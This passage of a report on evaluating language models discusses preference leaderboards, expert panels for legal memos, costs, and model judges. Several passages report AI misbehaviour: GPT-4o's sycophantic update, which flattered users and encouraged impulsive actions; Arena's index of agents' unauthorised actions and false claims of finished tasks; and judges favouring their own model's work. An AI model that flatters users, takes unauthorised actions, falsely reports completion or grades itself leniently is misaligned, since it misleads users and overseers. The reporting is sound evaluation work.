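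Li and colleagues made similar adjustments for headings, bold text and lists. With these adjustments, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect.

The adjustment raises the same problem as the debate about legal memos. Explaining its reasoning may make a model's answers both longer and better, and the adjustment would then lower the model's score too far. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised experiments would be needed to separate the effect of length from that of quality. In an expert test where the better system always writes more, as in JudgmentBench, the adjustment would have little data for separating them.

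Arena still uses style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as style, since voters may prefer the answer that loads first.

New biases can appear when the procedure changes. In 2026, Arena began converting some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected its ratings for both biases, but it could do so only because it had looked for them.

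### Whether other methods give the same ranking

If preference tracks real quality, other ways of asking people to judge the same outputs should produce similar rankings. Song and colleagues found that professional translators' choices and error markings produced almost identical rankings of whole systems.

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared more methods but had far fewer judges. The researchers, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, simulated a workplace assistant that answered a question about a page on their intranet. They tested four models and used two answers from each, one of its best and one of its worst. Four groups of five people judged the answers, each group in a different way:

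- scoring each answer on a five-point scale
- choosing the better of two answers
- choosing the best and worst of four answers
- saying whether an answer met a given criterion

The other two methods, interviews and written comments, explained people's choices but didn't produce rankings.

GPT-4 came first and Mistral 7B last under all four ranking methods. Under three of them, Llama 2 70B came second and Luminous Base, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, came third, but the two swapped places when people chose between pairs. Popp and colleagues say that rankings below first place "varied considerably", although the overall order changed only by that swap. They acknowledge that five people per method are too few to compare the models meaningfully. The participants had passed an English test but weren't chosen for their expertise.

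GPT-4 usually won on its average, which counted each model's best and worst answers equally, even though it hadn't written the best answer. Its two answers were both fairly good, while other models wrote one better answer and one much worse. A user who asks once could reasonably choose a different model from a user who asks several times and keeps the best answer.

Popp and colleagues also checked validity by measuring how closely each answer resembled a reference text. People's ratings correlated strongly with this similarity under all four methods. However, the researchers had used the same similarity score to choose each model's worst answer, which made a correlation more likely. The check is therefore weak evidence that any of the methods measured quality well.

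A model with a large lead in an expert test will probably still lead under a different method, but when a company is choosing between two close models, the result is likely to depend on the method.

### Whether the buyer's judgement settles the matter

A company that sells software to law firms might say that none of this matters, because lawyers who prefer longer memos will buy the product that writes them. Few methods are likely to predict what lawyers will choose better than a preference test, because it measures almost exactly that.

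But a vote records a first impression. A law firm that likes a model's memos at first may cancel three months later, after a partner finds that one missed a precedent. Much of the harm from such mistakes falls on the firm's client, who doesn't vote. The buyer's judgement justifies the test only if the votes are close to what the buyer would think after using the product and discovering its errors.

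Responding to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena's operators said that if testing before release helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", according to The Decoder. This is true only if what people vote for is also good for them, and if users receive the model that the voters tested.

In April 2025, the Llama 4 Maverick available to the public was not the version Meta had entered on Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entered version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version to the site and said it would update its policies.

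*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that testing many private versions biased Arena's results, and that Arena's rules also made it easier for some companies to optimise for votes. Companies that enter more models, and whose models appear more often, receive more of the public's questions, which they can use for training. The study estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

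To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. If the same happened on the site itself, a model could climb the rankings without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

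LMArena rejected much of this criticism. It pointed out that a model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes. It said that a policy published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the site showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a win rate of just under 52%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates of the gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

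LMArena's objection to the ArenaHard result is fair, and its estimate of the gain from luck is more believable than 100 points. But neither addresses the concern about validity. A developer who tests many different versions and releases the one voters like best gets a model that really is better at winning votes. More votes will confirm that but won't show whether the model is also more accurate.

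Arena has since adopted some of the critics' recommendations. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who offer a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired. But developers can still test several versions privately, and Arena doesn't publish results for versions they decide not to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended making all scores public and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

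Arena has also begun to measure things that votes miss. According to its changelog, in June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that tracks behaviour such as whether users download an agent's files or have to correct it. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which measures unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

Measures that replace votes with observed behaviour also need to be checked for validity. Arena's original score for how well agents responded to correction measured only whether they fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. An agent that made no mistakes therefore earned no credit, while one that made many had more chances to score. Arena changed the formula in September.

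### When users preferred a worse model

In the same month as the dispute over Llama 4, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, but withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety risk, partly because many people were using ChatGPT for personal advice.

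OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in online A/B tests seemed to like it. Neither kind of test was designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI's internal experts also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

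OpenAI went with the numbers despite the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The preferences that failed were ordinary users' immediate reactions. A person angry with a colleague may like an answer that takes their side and later regret the email it encouraged them to send. Training and testing both relied on users' reactions, which made the error harder to catch because the agreeable answers that training had encouraged also scored well in the test.

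The episode is weaker evidence about expert preference tests, because OpenAI didn't describe running one. Its experts were model designers who explored the new version freely and reported their impressions. They noticed a problem that hadn't shown up in the numbers, which supports giving experts a say. But a blinded comparison of single answers might not have revealed it either, since one flattering reply can pass for warmth. To detect the problem, experts may need to read long conversations and be asked to consider how the advice would affect the user.

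In response, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to experts' hands-on impressions, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

A company that sells legal software could apply the same principle to its memos. It would first reject any model that too often invents cases or misstates contracts, no matter how much the lawyers like its drafts. It would then use the lawyers' preferences to choose among the remaining models.

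## What a test costs in time and money

The price of an expert preference test depends mainly on how many comparisons it needs, how long each one takes and what the experts charge. The organiser also has to prepare tasks, recruit and train experts, generate outputs and check the results:

cost = (*N* × *t* × *w*) / *u* + tasks + recruitment + outputs + checking

Here *N* is the number of usable comparisons, *t* is the hours per comparison, *w* is the hourly rate and *u* is the share of votes the organiser can use.

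If lawyers agree with one another 71% of the time, the legal software company needs about 465 comparisons for a good chance of detecting a model that writes the better memo on 60% of tasks. Suppose each comparison uses a different memo and takes 20 minutes, lawyers charge $125 an hour, and one vote in ten is unusable.

| Part of the test | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 517 votes, 20 minutes each | $21,500 |
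| Tasks | 465 tasks, half an hour of a lawyer's time each | $29,100 |
| Recruitment and training | 20 lawyers, two hours each | $5,000 |
| Outputs | 930 memos at 76 cents | $700 |
| Checking | 40 hours at $125 | $5,000 |
| Total | | $61,300 |

The votes make up only about a third of the total. The tasks cost more, but the company can use them again.

Model outputs cost almost nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional's GDPval deliverable cost $361 on average, 474 times as much as GPT-5's, which puts GPT-5's cost at about 76 cents. Testing a model against human work can therefore be much more expensive. Commissioning 465 new memos at $361 each would add about $168,000, so the company would do better to use memos its lawyers have already written, if their clients allow it.

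Unusable votes can also change which experts are cheapest. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers also had to pay those whose work they discarded, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students, whom the researchers recruited more carefully, cost $68.75. The price per usable vote is therefore a better basis for comparison than the hourly rate.

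### The price of grading GDPval

GDPval used 1,980 comparisons per model, and each took over an hour on average. Grading one model therefore took at least 1,980 hours, or about 50 working weeks for one person. At that rate, grading all seven models would take at least 13,860 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

The price of a test depends on the hourly rate used for graders' time. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median wage for each grader's occupation, which averages about $47 an hour. They note that this is probably below the market rate for people with so much experience. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues used $1,000 an hour for lawyers at two large firms and $125 for lawyers recruited through Snorkel AI.

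| Hourly rate | Cost of 1,980 hours |
|---|---|
| $47 | about $94,000 |
| $125 | about $250,000 |
| $1,000 | about $2 million |

These figures are illustrations, not OpenAI's bill. Most of GDPval's graders weren't lawyers, and the paper says only that its experts were "well compensated".

JudgmentBench's $48,500 is also an estimate of value rather than spending, because some lawyers worked for free. It covers 242 hours of both preference and rubric judgements. The two rates imply that the law firms supplied only about 21 of those hours but 43% of the value.

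The choice of expert can affect the budget more than the number of votes does. But a higher rate doesn't guarantee better judgement, since the most experienced lawyers in JudgmentBench did worst.

### Why some comparisons take seconds and others over an hour

At the low end, eight people in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chose which of two captions better described an image. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people compared two long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

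| What people compared | Time per comparison |
|---|---|
| Two captions for one image | 9.5 seconds (average) |
| Two legal drafts in JudgmentBench | 1.9 minutes (median) |
| Two long answers to a difficult question | 7 minutes |
| Professional deliverables in GDPval | over an hour (average) |
| GDPval deliverables, when the grader was new to the task | 109 minutes (average) |

Much of the difference in time comes from reading. Minni and colleagues attribute a large part of even their ten seconds to reading the captions. A GDPval grader had to understand the request, open an average of about two reference files per task, and inspect deliverables that could include spreadsheets, slides or video. The work took a professional about seven hours, so a grader could hardly check it properly in two minutes.

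The time also varies within a profession. In JudgmentBench, each task involved judging three drafts by one of two methods. The median time per task was 5.4 minutes for a question about which form to file with a proxy statement and 21.6 minutes for counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief. A company that bases its budget on a pilot with simple research questions could run out of money when the lawyers reach the briefs.

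In the study of long answers, asking for written reasons added only 9% to the time a comparison took. People spent 419 seconds when they just chose an answer, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and described what was wrong. The difference was small because they had to read both answers and think about their preference either way. GDPval's detailed justifications may have taken longer to write, but dropping the reasons will probably save an organiser little money.

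### What experts miss when they judge quickly

Yang and colleagues told their lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgement, but most spent far less. At the median pace, a lawyer reading at an ordinary speed could get through only about 1,500 words in the time taken for all three comparisons in a task. Many lawyers must have skimmed, since in a quarter of the comparisons one draft was more than 960 words longer than the other.

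Preferences matched the intended order somewhat more often in the slower half of the work (70.8%) than in the faster half (64.9%). It takes about 86 independent votes to detect a win rate of 64.9% with 80% power, but only 43 to detect one of 70.8%. On these figures, quick votes save money only if they take less than half as long as slow ones.

Speed may not have caused the whole difference, because the lawyers weren't randomly assigned to work quickly or slowly. Careful lawyers may simply be better judges. When Yang and colleagues pooled the votes in each half, the two halves also ranked the drafts about equally well, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.72.

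If nobody has time to look up citations, 50 lawyers can miss the same invented case, so quick votes are better for judging structure and clarity than legal accuracy. If the company wants lawyers to judge accuracy too, it has to pay for the time they need to open the contract and check the clauses.

### Expert hours and calendar time

The 517 votes in the company's test would take about 172 hours. How many weeks that takes depends on how many lawyers take part and how much time each can spare:

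weeks = setup and checking + total hours / (experts × hours per expert per week)

Suppose recruitment, a short pilot and the final checks take three weeks. Ten lawyers who each work five hours a week would finish voting in 3.4 weeks, for a total of 6.4 weeks. Forty lawyers would finish voting in less than a week, for a total of 3.9 weeks. Quadrupling the panel shortens the test by only about 40%, and training the extra 30 lawyers would cost another $7,500.

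A shortage of specialists in one field can delay the whole test. GDPval has five tasks per occupation, which makes 45 comparisons for each model. If only three nurses are available and each has five hours a week, their comparisons take at least three weeks, even if plenty of software developers are available. In JudgmentBench, lawyers skipped one task, a summary of a credit agreement for a securities filing, 22% of the times they reached it. A company that needs experts in that area may have to wait for them.

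Some of the clearest reports of turnaround come from projects that labelled or prepared data:

- In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. Experts needed only several hours to refine existing labels, but the paper warns that their limited availability would make large-scale labelling difficult.
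- In *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), 23 people prepared a Korean professional benchmark in eight business days, including setup. The total cost of about $14,000, at an average of $8.83 an hour, implies that each worked about 69 hours, or roughly full time.
- In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), 38 experts prepared test data for $48,700. The organisers spread each expert's work over 30 to 60 days to prevent mistakes caused by fatigue.

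These tasks differ from comparing memos, but the pattern is probably similar. People who can work full time finish in days, while practising professionals take longer because they fit the work around their jobs. Rushing them may also make their judgements worse.

Online A/B tests aren't necessarily faster, since they can also take weeks, but they need little expert time while they run.

A wait of several weeks matters because leading developers release new models every few months, and sometimes sooner. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts for JudgmentBench, and Yang and colleagues could include Claude Opus 4.8 when they later expanded their set of AI judges. If a provider releases a model every 13 weeks, a company that takes six weeks to test each one can use it for only seven weeks before the next arrives.

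Anthropic says teams without automated tests face weeks of testing when a better model comes out, while teams with them can upgrade in days. It gives no measurements, but the company's six-week schedule fits its description of teams without automated tests. A standing panel of lawyers who already know the procedure would remove much of the setup time. Harvey's monthly contest suggests regular expert tests are practical for a company with steady access to lawyers.

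### Choosing tasks that separate the systems

If two systems write almost identical memos, a lawyer can spend 20 minutes comparing them without learning which system is better. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tried to reduce such ties by showing people the most informative prompts first.

They used the probability that each model had assigned to each token of its own answer. For each prompt, they calculated how far these probabilities differed between the two models:

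KL = Σ *pᵢ*ᴬ log(*pᵢ*ᴬ / *pᵢ*ᴮ)

Here *pᵢ*ᴬ is model A's probability for the token in position *i* of its answer, and *pᵢ*ᴮ is model B's probability for the token in the same position of its own answer. The researchers scaled each model's probabilities to add up to one, then ranked the prompts from the largest difference to the smallest.

In a comparison of two sizes of the Flan-T5 model, the top-ranked fifth of prompts produced 54.6% fewer ties than a random selection. For two versions of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22.4%. But in a comparison of Flan-T5 with Dolly, the top fifth produced slightly more ties than random prompts. Ranking prompts by a related measure, cross-entropy, reduced ties by 9.9% in that comparison.

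The method therefore looks most useful for comparing versions of the same system, which often give similar answers. However, all these models are far weaker than current ones, and some commercial providers don't disclose the probabilities the method needs.

Reducing ties also cuts the number of comparisons by a smaller percentage than it cuts the ties themselves. If 20% of random comparisons end in a tie, the company needs about 581 comparisons to get 465 with a winner. Cutting the tie rate by 54.6% would reduce that to about 512, a saving of 12%. The saving would be larger if ties were more common.

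Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested other ways to choose tasks for translation and summarisation. Some methods favoured tasks on which the systems' outputs differed most or automatic scores varied most. The researchers also developed a way to predict useful tasks from the source text, before any system has produced an output. They needed only about 70% of the test data to get the same result as with the full set. If that held for legal memos, the company would save about 140 comparisons, or $5,800 at $125 an hour.

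Selecting tasks this way changes what the win rate measures. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method can over-represent some kinds of difficulty and under-represent areas where the models behave alike. They intended it to decide which prompts to evaluate first, not to exclude any. A model that wins 65% of the selected comparisons may do no better than its rival on most of a lawyer's ordinary assignments. The company can use selected tasks to find where two systems differ, but it needs a random sample to estimate how often customers would notice the difference.

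### Stopping early and spreading the votes

Stopping a test early can save a lot of money when one model is clearly better. If the new model's true win rate is 70%, a betting test needs only about 40 votes on average, so a company that had budgeted for 465 votes could save more than $17,000 in lawyers' time.

Early stopping works best when votes arrive gradually, but spreading them out makes the test take longer. If 40 lawyers cast all their votes in the same week, the company will have paid for most of the votes before it can act on the result. Sending out the memos in batches is a compromise.

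A company with dozens of candidate prompts can also save money by comparing some of them less often than others. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a method that divides a fixed budget between quick thumbs-up ratings and comparisons, adjusting the mix as results come in. The method is better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to making a final choice between two systems.

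The number of lawyers per memo also affects the cost. If votes were the only expense, it would be cheapest to have each memo judged once. But new tasks cost money too. For a correlation *r* between votes on the same task, the cheapest number of votes per task is:

*m* = √[(cost of a task / cost of a vote) × (1 − *r*) / *r*]

In the company's test, a task takes 30 minutes to prepare and a vote takes 20. If *r* is 0.4, the formula gives 1.5 votes per memo. The table shows how many hours it would take to collect as much information as 465 independent votes provide:

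| Lawyers per memo | Memos | Votes | Hours for tasks and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 465 | 465 | 388 |
| 2 | 326 | 652 | 380 |
| 3 | 279 | 837 | 419 |
| 9 | 217 | 1,953 | 760 |

One or two lawyers per memo cost about the same, but nine would cost twice as much. Two is better here because the organiser can then measure how much they agree. More votes per task make sense when tasks are expensive to create. If a new task takes seven hours to create and a vote takes one, as in GDPval, the best number is about three votes per task.

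*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* also found that more items with fewer ratings each worked better when the measure was a count of wins. However, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that accounting for raters' individual habits increased the total budget needed for a significant result.

### Reusing earlier judgements

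Votes on old outputs remain useful as long as the systems that produced them haven't changed. Suppose the company has compared five systems on 100 tasks, with five lawyers voting on each pair of systems for every task, and collected 5,000 votes. Adding a sixth system creates five new pairs and requires 2,500 more votes, while repeating the whole test with six systems would require 7,500. If the company only wants to know whether the new system beats its current one, 500 votes are enough.

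A fixed human baseline offers a similar saving. GDPval compares every model with the same professionals' work, so testing a new model takes only 1,980 more comparisons. However, a model that beats the professionals more often than another model does might still lose to that model when experts compare the two models' work directly.

Experts can also save reading time by ranking more than two outputs at once, as GDPval's graders sometimes did. A lawyer who ranks four memos reads each one once and provides six pairwise results, while six separate comparisons would take 12 readings. But the six results come from one person's view of one task, so they contain less information than six votes from different lawyers on different tasks.

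A small change to a system may leave some outputs unchanged. If a new citation format leaves 300 of the 465 memos identical, the organiser can record those as ties and send only the other 165 to lawyers. This works only if the system reproduces the same text when nothing relevant has changed, which many language models don't do by default.

Old votes become less useful when conditions change. A new prompt produces new memos, which the old votes don't cover, and lawyers who have used AI for a year may expect more than they did at first. Reusing tasks can also mislead, because a team that has spent months fixing its system's failures on the same 465 memos may have improved it mainly on those. The company can save money by reusing most of its tasks, but it should keep some unseen by the team until the final decision.

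## How closely faster proxies match the experts

The legal software company's developers need a faster way than a six-week expert test to find out whether this morning's prompt change helped. A proxy can give them a quick result, but it is worth using only if it usually picks the system the lawyers would have picked. How often it does depends on the kind of proxy, the work being judged and how close the two systems are in quality.

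### Types of proxy and their speed

| Proxy | How it works | Typical speed | Main weakness for legal memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | A program tests something definite, such as whether a cited case exists | Seconds | Covers only what a program can look up |
| Rubric scoring by a model | A language model marks one memo against a fixed list of criteria | Seconds to minutes | Often gives two different memos the same score |
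| Pairwise model judge | A language model reads two memos and picks the better one | Seconds to minutes | May favour a position, a style or its own work |
| Reward model | A model trained on past preferences gives each memo a number | About a second | Reflects the preferences of the people who supplied its training data |

Applying a rubric faster doesn't improve its criteria. In JudgmentBench, lawyers' rubric scores matched the intended order of two drafts only 54.2% of the time. A model that gave the same scores would save a lot of time but match the intended order no more often.

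Pairwise judging needs more calls to the model than scoring does. For five systems and 100 tasks, scoring takes 500 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 2,000. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that most strong judges ranked systems about as well when they compared each one only with a fixed reference system, which needs far fewer calls.

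Judges also differ in the information they have. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of model judges, separates those that only read the material they are given from those that run their own checks. Chi and colleagues tested the difference on AI-built websites. A judge that read only the code matched users' votes 65.6% of the time. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a record of an AI agent using the site for 30 actions raised it to 69.1%. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with the extra material.

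More thorough checking takes longer. Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a run in which OpenAI's automated GDPval grader failed on one task because it did not finish within an hour.

Reward models are fast once trained, but training takes a lot of votes. Chi and colleagues used 20,160 public votes to train one that matched later votes up to 70.2% of the time. At 20 minutes per vote and $125 an hour, that many votes from lawyers would cost $840,000. Most companies would have to use a reward model trained on other people's preferences.

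### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

A company can check a proxy against its experts by counting how often both choose the same memo from a pair, or by comparing the rankings of systems that their choices produce. A proxy that often disagrees with the experts on individual pairs can still rank the systems much as they do.

A judge's random mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, just as experts' mistakes do. If lawyers prefer model A's memo in 60% of pairs and the judge agrees with them on 65% of pairs, the judge gives A a win rate of 53%. It is wrong on about a third of pairs, but some of its mistakes favour A and others favour model B, so they largely cancel out. It would put A ahead in more than 99% of tests with 2,000 pairs.

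Gao and colleagues tested 12 judges on 18 language models and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. With prompts from the Arena Hard set and A-or-B choices, GPT-4o reached a rank correlation of 0.94, and the freely downloadable Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.93. Small models did much worse, and one version of Mistral 7B reached only 0.28.

Judges usually produced worse rankings when asked to rate how much better one answer was on a five-point scale than when asked only which was better, especially if they were weaker judges. Strong judges did about as well scoring one answer at a time as comparing two, while weaker judges generally did better comparing two.

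The high correlations come partly from easy comparisons. A list of 18 models includes some that are far apart in quality, and any reasonable judge will rank those correctly. When Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs too close for the public's votes to separate, nearly every judge did much worse.

They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For GPT-4o with prompts from another set, Alpaca Eval, tau fell by 0.25 when the models' ratings were within about 40 points of each other, so roughly one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. With a 40-point gap, the higher-rated model wins about 56% of the time, and a company is likely to face choices this close.

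Gao and colleagues also found that the best judges of single pairs were not always the best at ranking systems, even on the same data. A ranking depends less on how many mistakes the judge makes than on which system those mistakes favour, so a company that picks its judge by agreement on pairs may pick the wrong one.

### Why more scores make a biased judge more certain

Suppose lawyers prefer model A's memos to model B's 52% of the time, and the company can use one of two judges. The first agrees with the lawyers on only 75% of pairs, but its mistakes are random, so it gives A a win rate of 51%. The second agrees with them on 95% of pairs, but all its mistakes favour B, so it gives A a win rate of only 47%.

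| Pairs judged | Chance that the noisy judge puts A ahead | Chance that the tilted judge puts A ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 98% | almost 0% |

As the number of pairs grows, the noisy judge's overall result becomes more likely to favor the better model, while the tilted judge's becomes more likely to favor the worse one. After 10,000 pairs, the tilted judge's 95% confidence interval for A is a narrow 46% to 48%, well below the lawyers' actual figure of 52%.

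Real judges usually make random errors and are also biased towards one system, which is worse than either fault alone. Random errors shrink the measured gap between two systems, so a smaller bias can reverse it. If its errors were only random, the judge that agrees with lawyers 65% of the time would turn a 60% win rate for A into 53%. A five-point bias towards B lowers that to 48%, so the judge picks B even though the lawyers clearly preferred A.

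Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove a general version of this result. They study a manager who has to choose between several set-ups of a service, such as a customer support desk, using a judge's scores. The judge's average score for set-up *k* on case *x* is:

judge's score = verified score + *bₖ*(*x*)

Here *bₖ*(*x*) is the judge's bias. A bias that is the same for every set-up cancels out of the comparison. But if the bias differs between set-ups by an unknown amount, no number of judge scores can guarantee that the manager finds the best set-up.

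*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or try to correct them, for example by asking several times or with several prompts and combining the answers. Combining answers reduces random variation, but if the judge scores long memos higher however the company words the question, the combined answer will still favour them.

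### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built their grader from GPT-5, with reasoning set to high. Like the experts, it compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's. It could open the files and run Python. On average, it agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% for two experts with each other.

The five-point gap in agreement understates how much less accurate the grader is than an expert. If all mistakes are independent, an expert is right about 82% of the time, but a grader that matches such experts 65.7% of the time is right only about 74% of the time. Asking the same grader three times helps much less than asking three experts, because the grader is likely to repeat many of its mistakes.

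Patwardhan and colleagues left 12 of the 220 open tasks out of the agreement figures because the grader couldn't mark them. Some needed internet access, which the grader lacked, and three software tasks needed programming languages other than Python. The grader also struggled with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts could make a document look different from what a client would see. The 65.7% agreement figure therefore covers only tasks the grader could mark, and a company with many audio or design tasks would still need people for those.

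The grader agreed with experts less often when it assessed strong OpenAI models. The difficulty of judging strong models may not fully explain this. Experts also disagree with each other more about strong models, but the grader came closer to their level of agreement when it assessed other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

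The Inspect Evals run produced a higher score than the official leaderboard shows. The Inspect Evals developers had GPT-5 attempt the tasks at a low level of reasoning and sent the results to OpenAI's grader, which gave an average score of 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. The leaderboard gives 31.9% for wins alone and 34.6% with ties included.

Some of the gap may reflect better work rather than grader error, because the model had different tools from those in OpenAI's own runs and so produced different files. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 was grading GPT-5's work and scored it too high. The margin of error can't show which explanation is right, because it came from grading each submission three times and resampling the grades. That measures how much the grader's scores vary, not how far they differ from experts' scores.

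### Safety research proposals and legal answers

Judging research ideas is harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each group of three. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

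Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear preference, meaning that one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and gave them scores out of five that differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Nearly all the models were within the range that guessing would produce. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would match the preferences 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they simulated the comparison with scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

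With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. The gap between people and the best model is more convincing, but they worked under different conditions. The researchers had discussed the proposals before settling on their preferences, while the models worked alone. One reader discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had written out little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

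One unusually clear cause of the models' mistakes was that they often judged a proposal by how well it answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed a test for. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

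A judge of legal memos could fail in the same way. If a client asks only whether it can end a contract, the better memo may also warn that doing so would trigger a penalty. A judge that rewards memos for sticking to the question would rate the memo without that warning higher.

Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting the experts' preferences, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A company that upgrades its judge therefore needs to repeat the comparison with the experts, because a model that is better at most work may be no better at this task.

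Model judges appear to do much better on law. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the preferred answer 86.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 83.7% and the best reward model 78.1%. Training on law did not guarantee good judgement, since a specialised legal model reached 74.7% overall and only 54.8% on legal writing.

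These figures are too optimistic for a company comparing two good systems. Huang, Zhou and colleagues used a program or a language model to score the answers against a rubric, and kept only pairs with a clear gap between the scores. An annotator then checked each pair, and any pair where the annotator disagreed with the automatic score was dropped. That removed many of the pairs on which people and models differ, which are the ones that would show how good a judge is. The preferred answers were also a third longer on average, which would have helped a judge biased towards longer answers.

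When people rechecked a sample of the pairs, they agreed about 80% of the time. The best judge's higher score doesn't mean it is better than a lawyer, because the selection had favoured verdicts a model could reproduce.

Giving the judges a reference answer as well raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. A company that already has good memos by its own lawyers could use them as reference answers. But the gain was smaller for writing, and GPT-4o got slightly worse at judging writing.

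### When every answer is already correct

Two leading models may both get the law right in every memo, so a correctness check can't distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a judge could still tell which model was more capable from how each had worked.

The researchers took test problems that the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved. They gave the judge only correct solutions to these problems, some by older models of known ability and some by newer ones. They used the judge's comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder problems.

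Pairwise judging worked best, with an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.01 when the judge scored one solution at a time. Assuming every new model was as good as the average older one gave an error about 5.3 times that of pairwise judging. Simple features such as solution length were much less informative, so the judge was probably using more than surface style.

This supports using comparisons when two systems' scores are too close to tell them apart. But the standard for judging the comparisons was performance on harder problems, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily write the memo a lawyer prefers.

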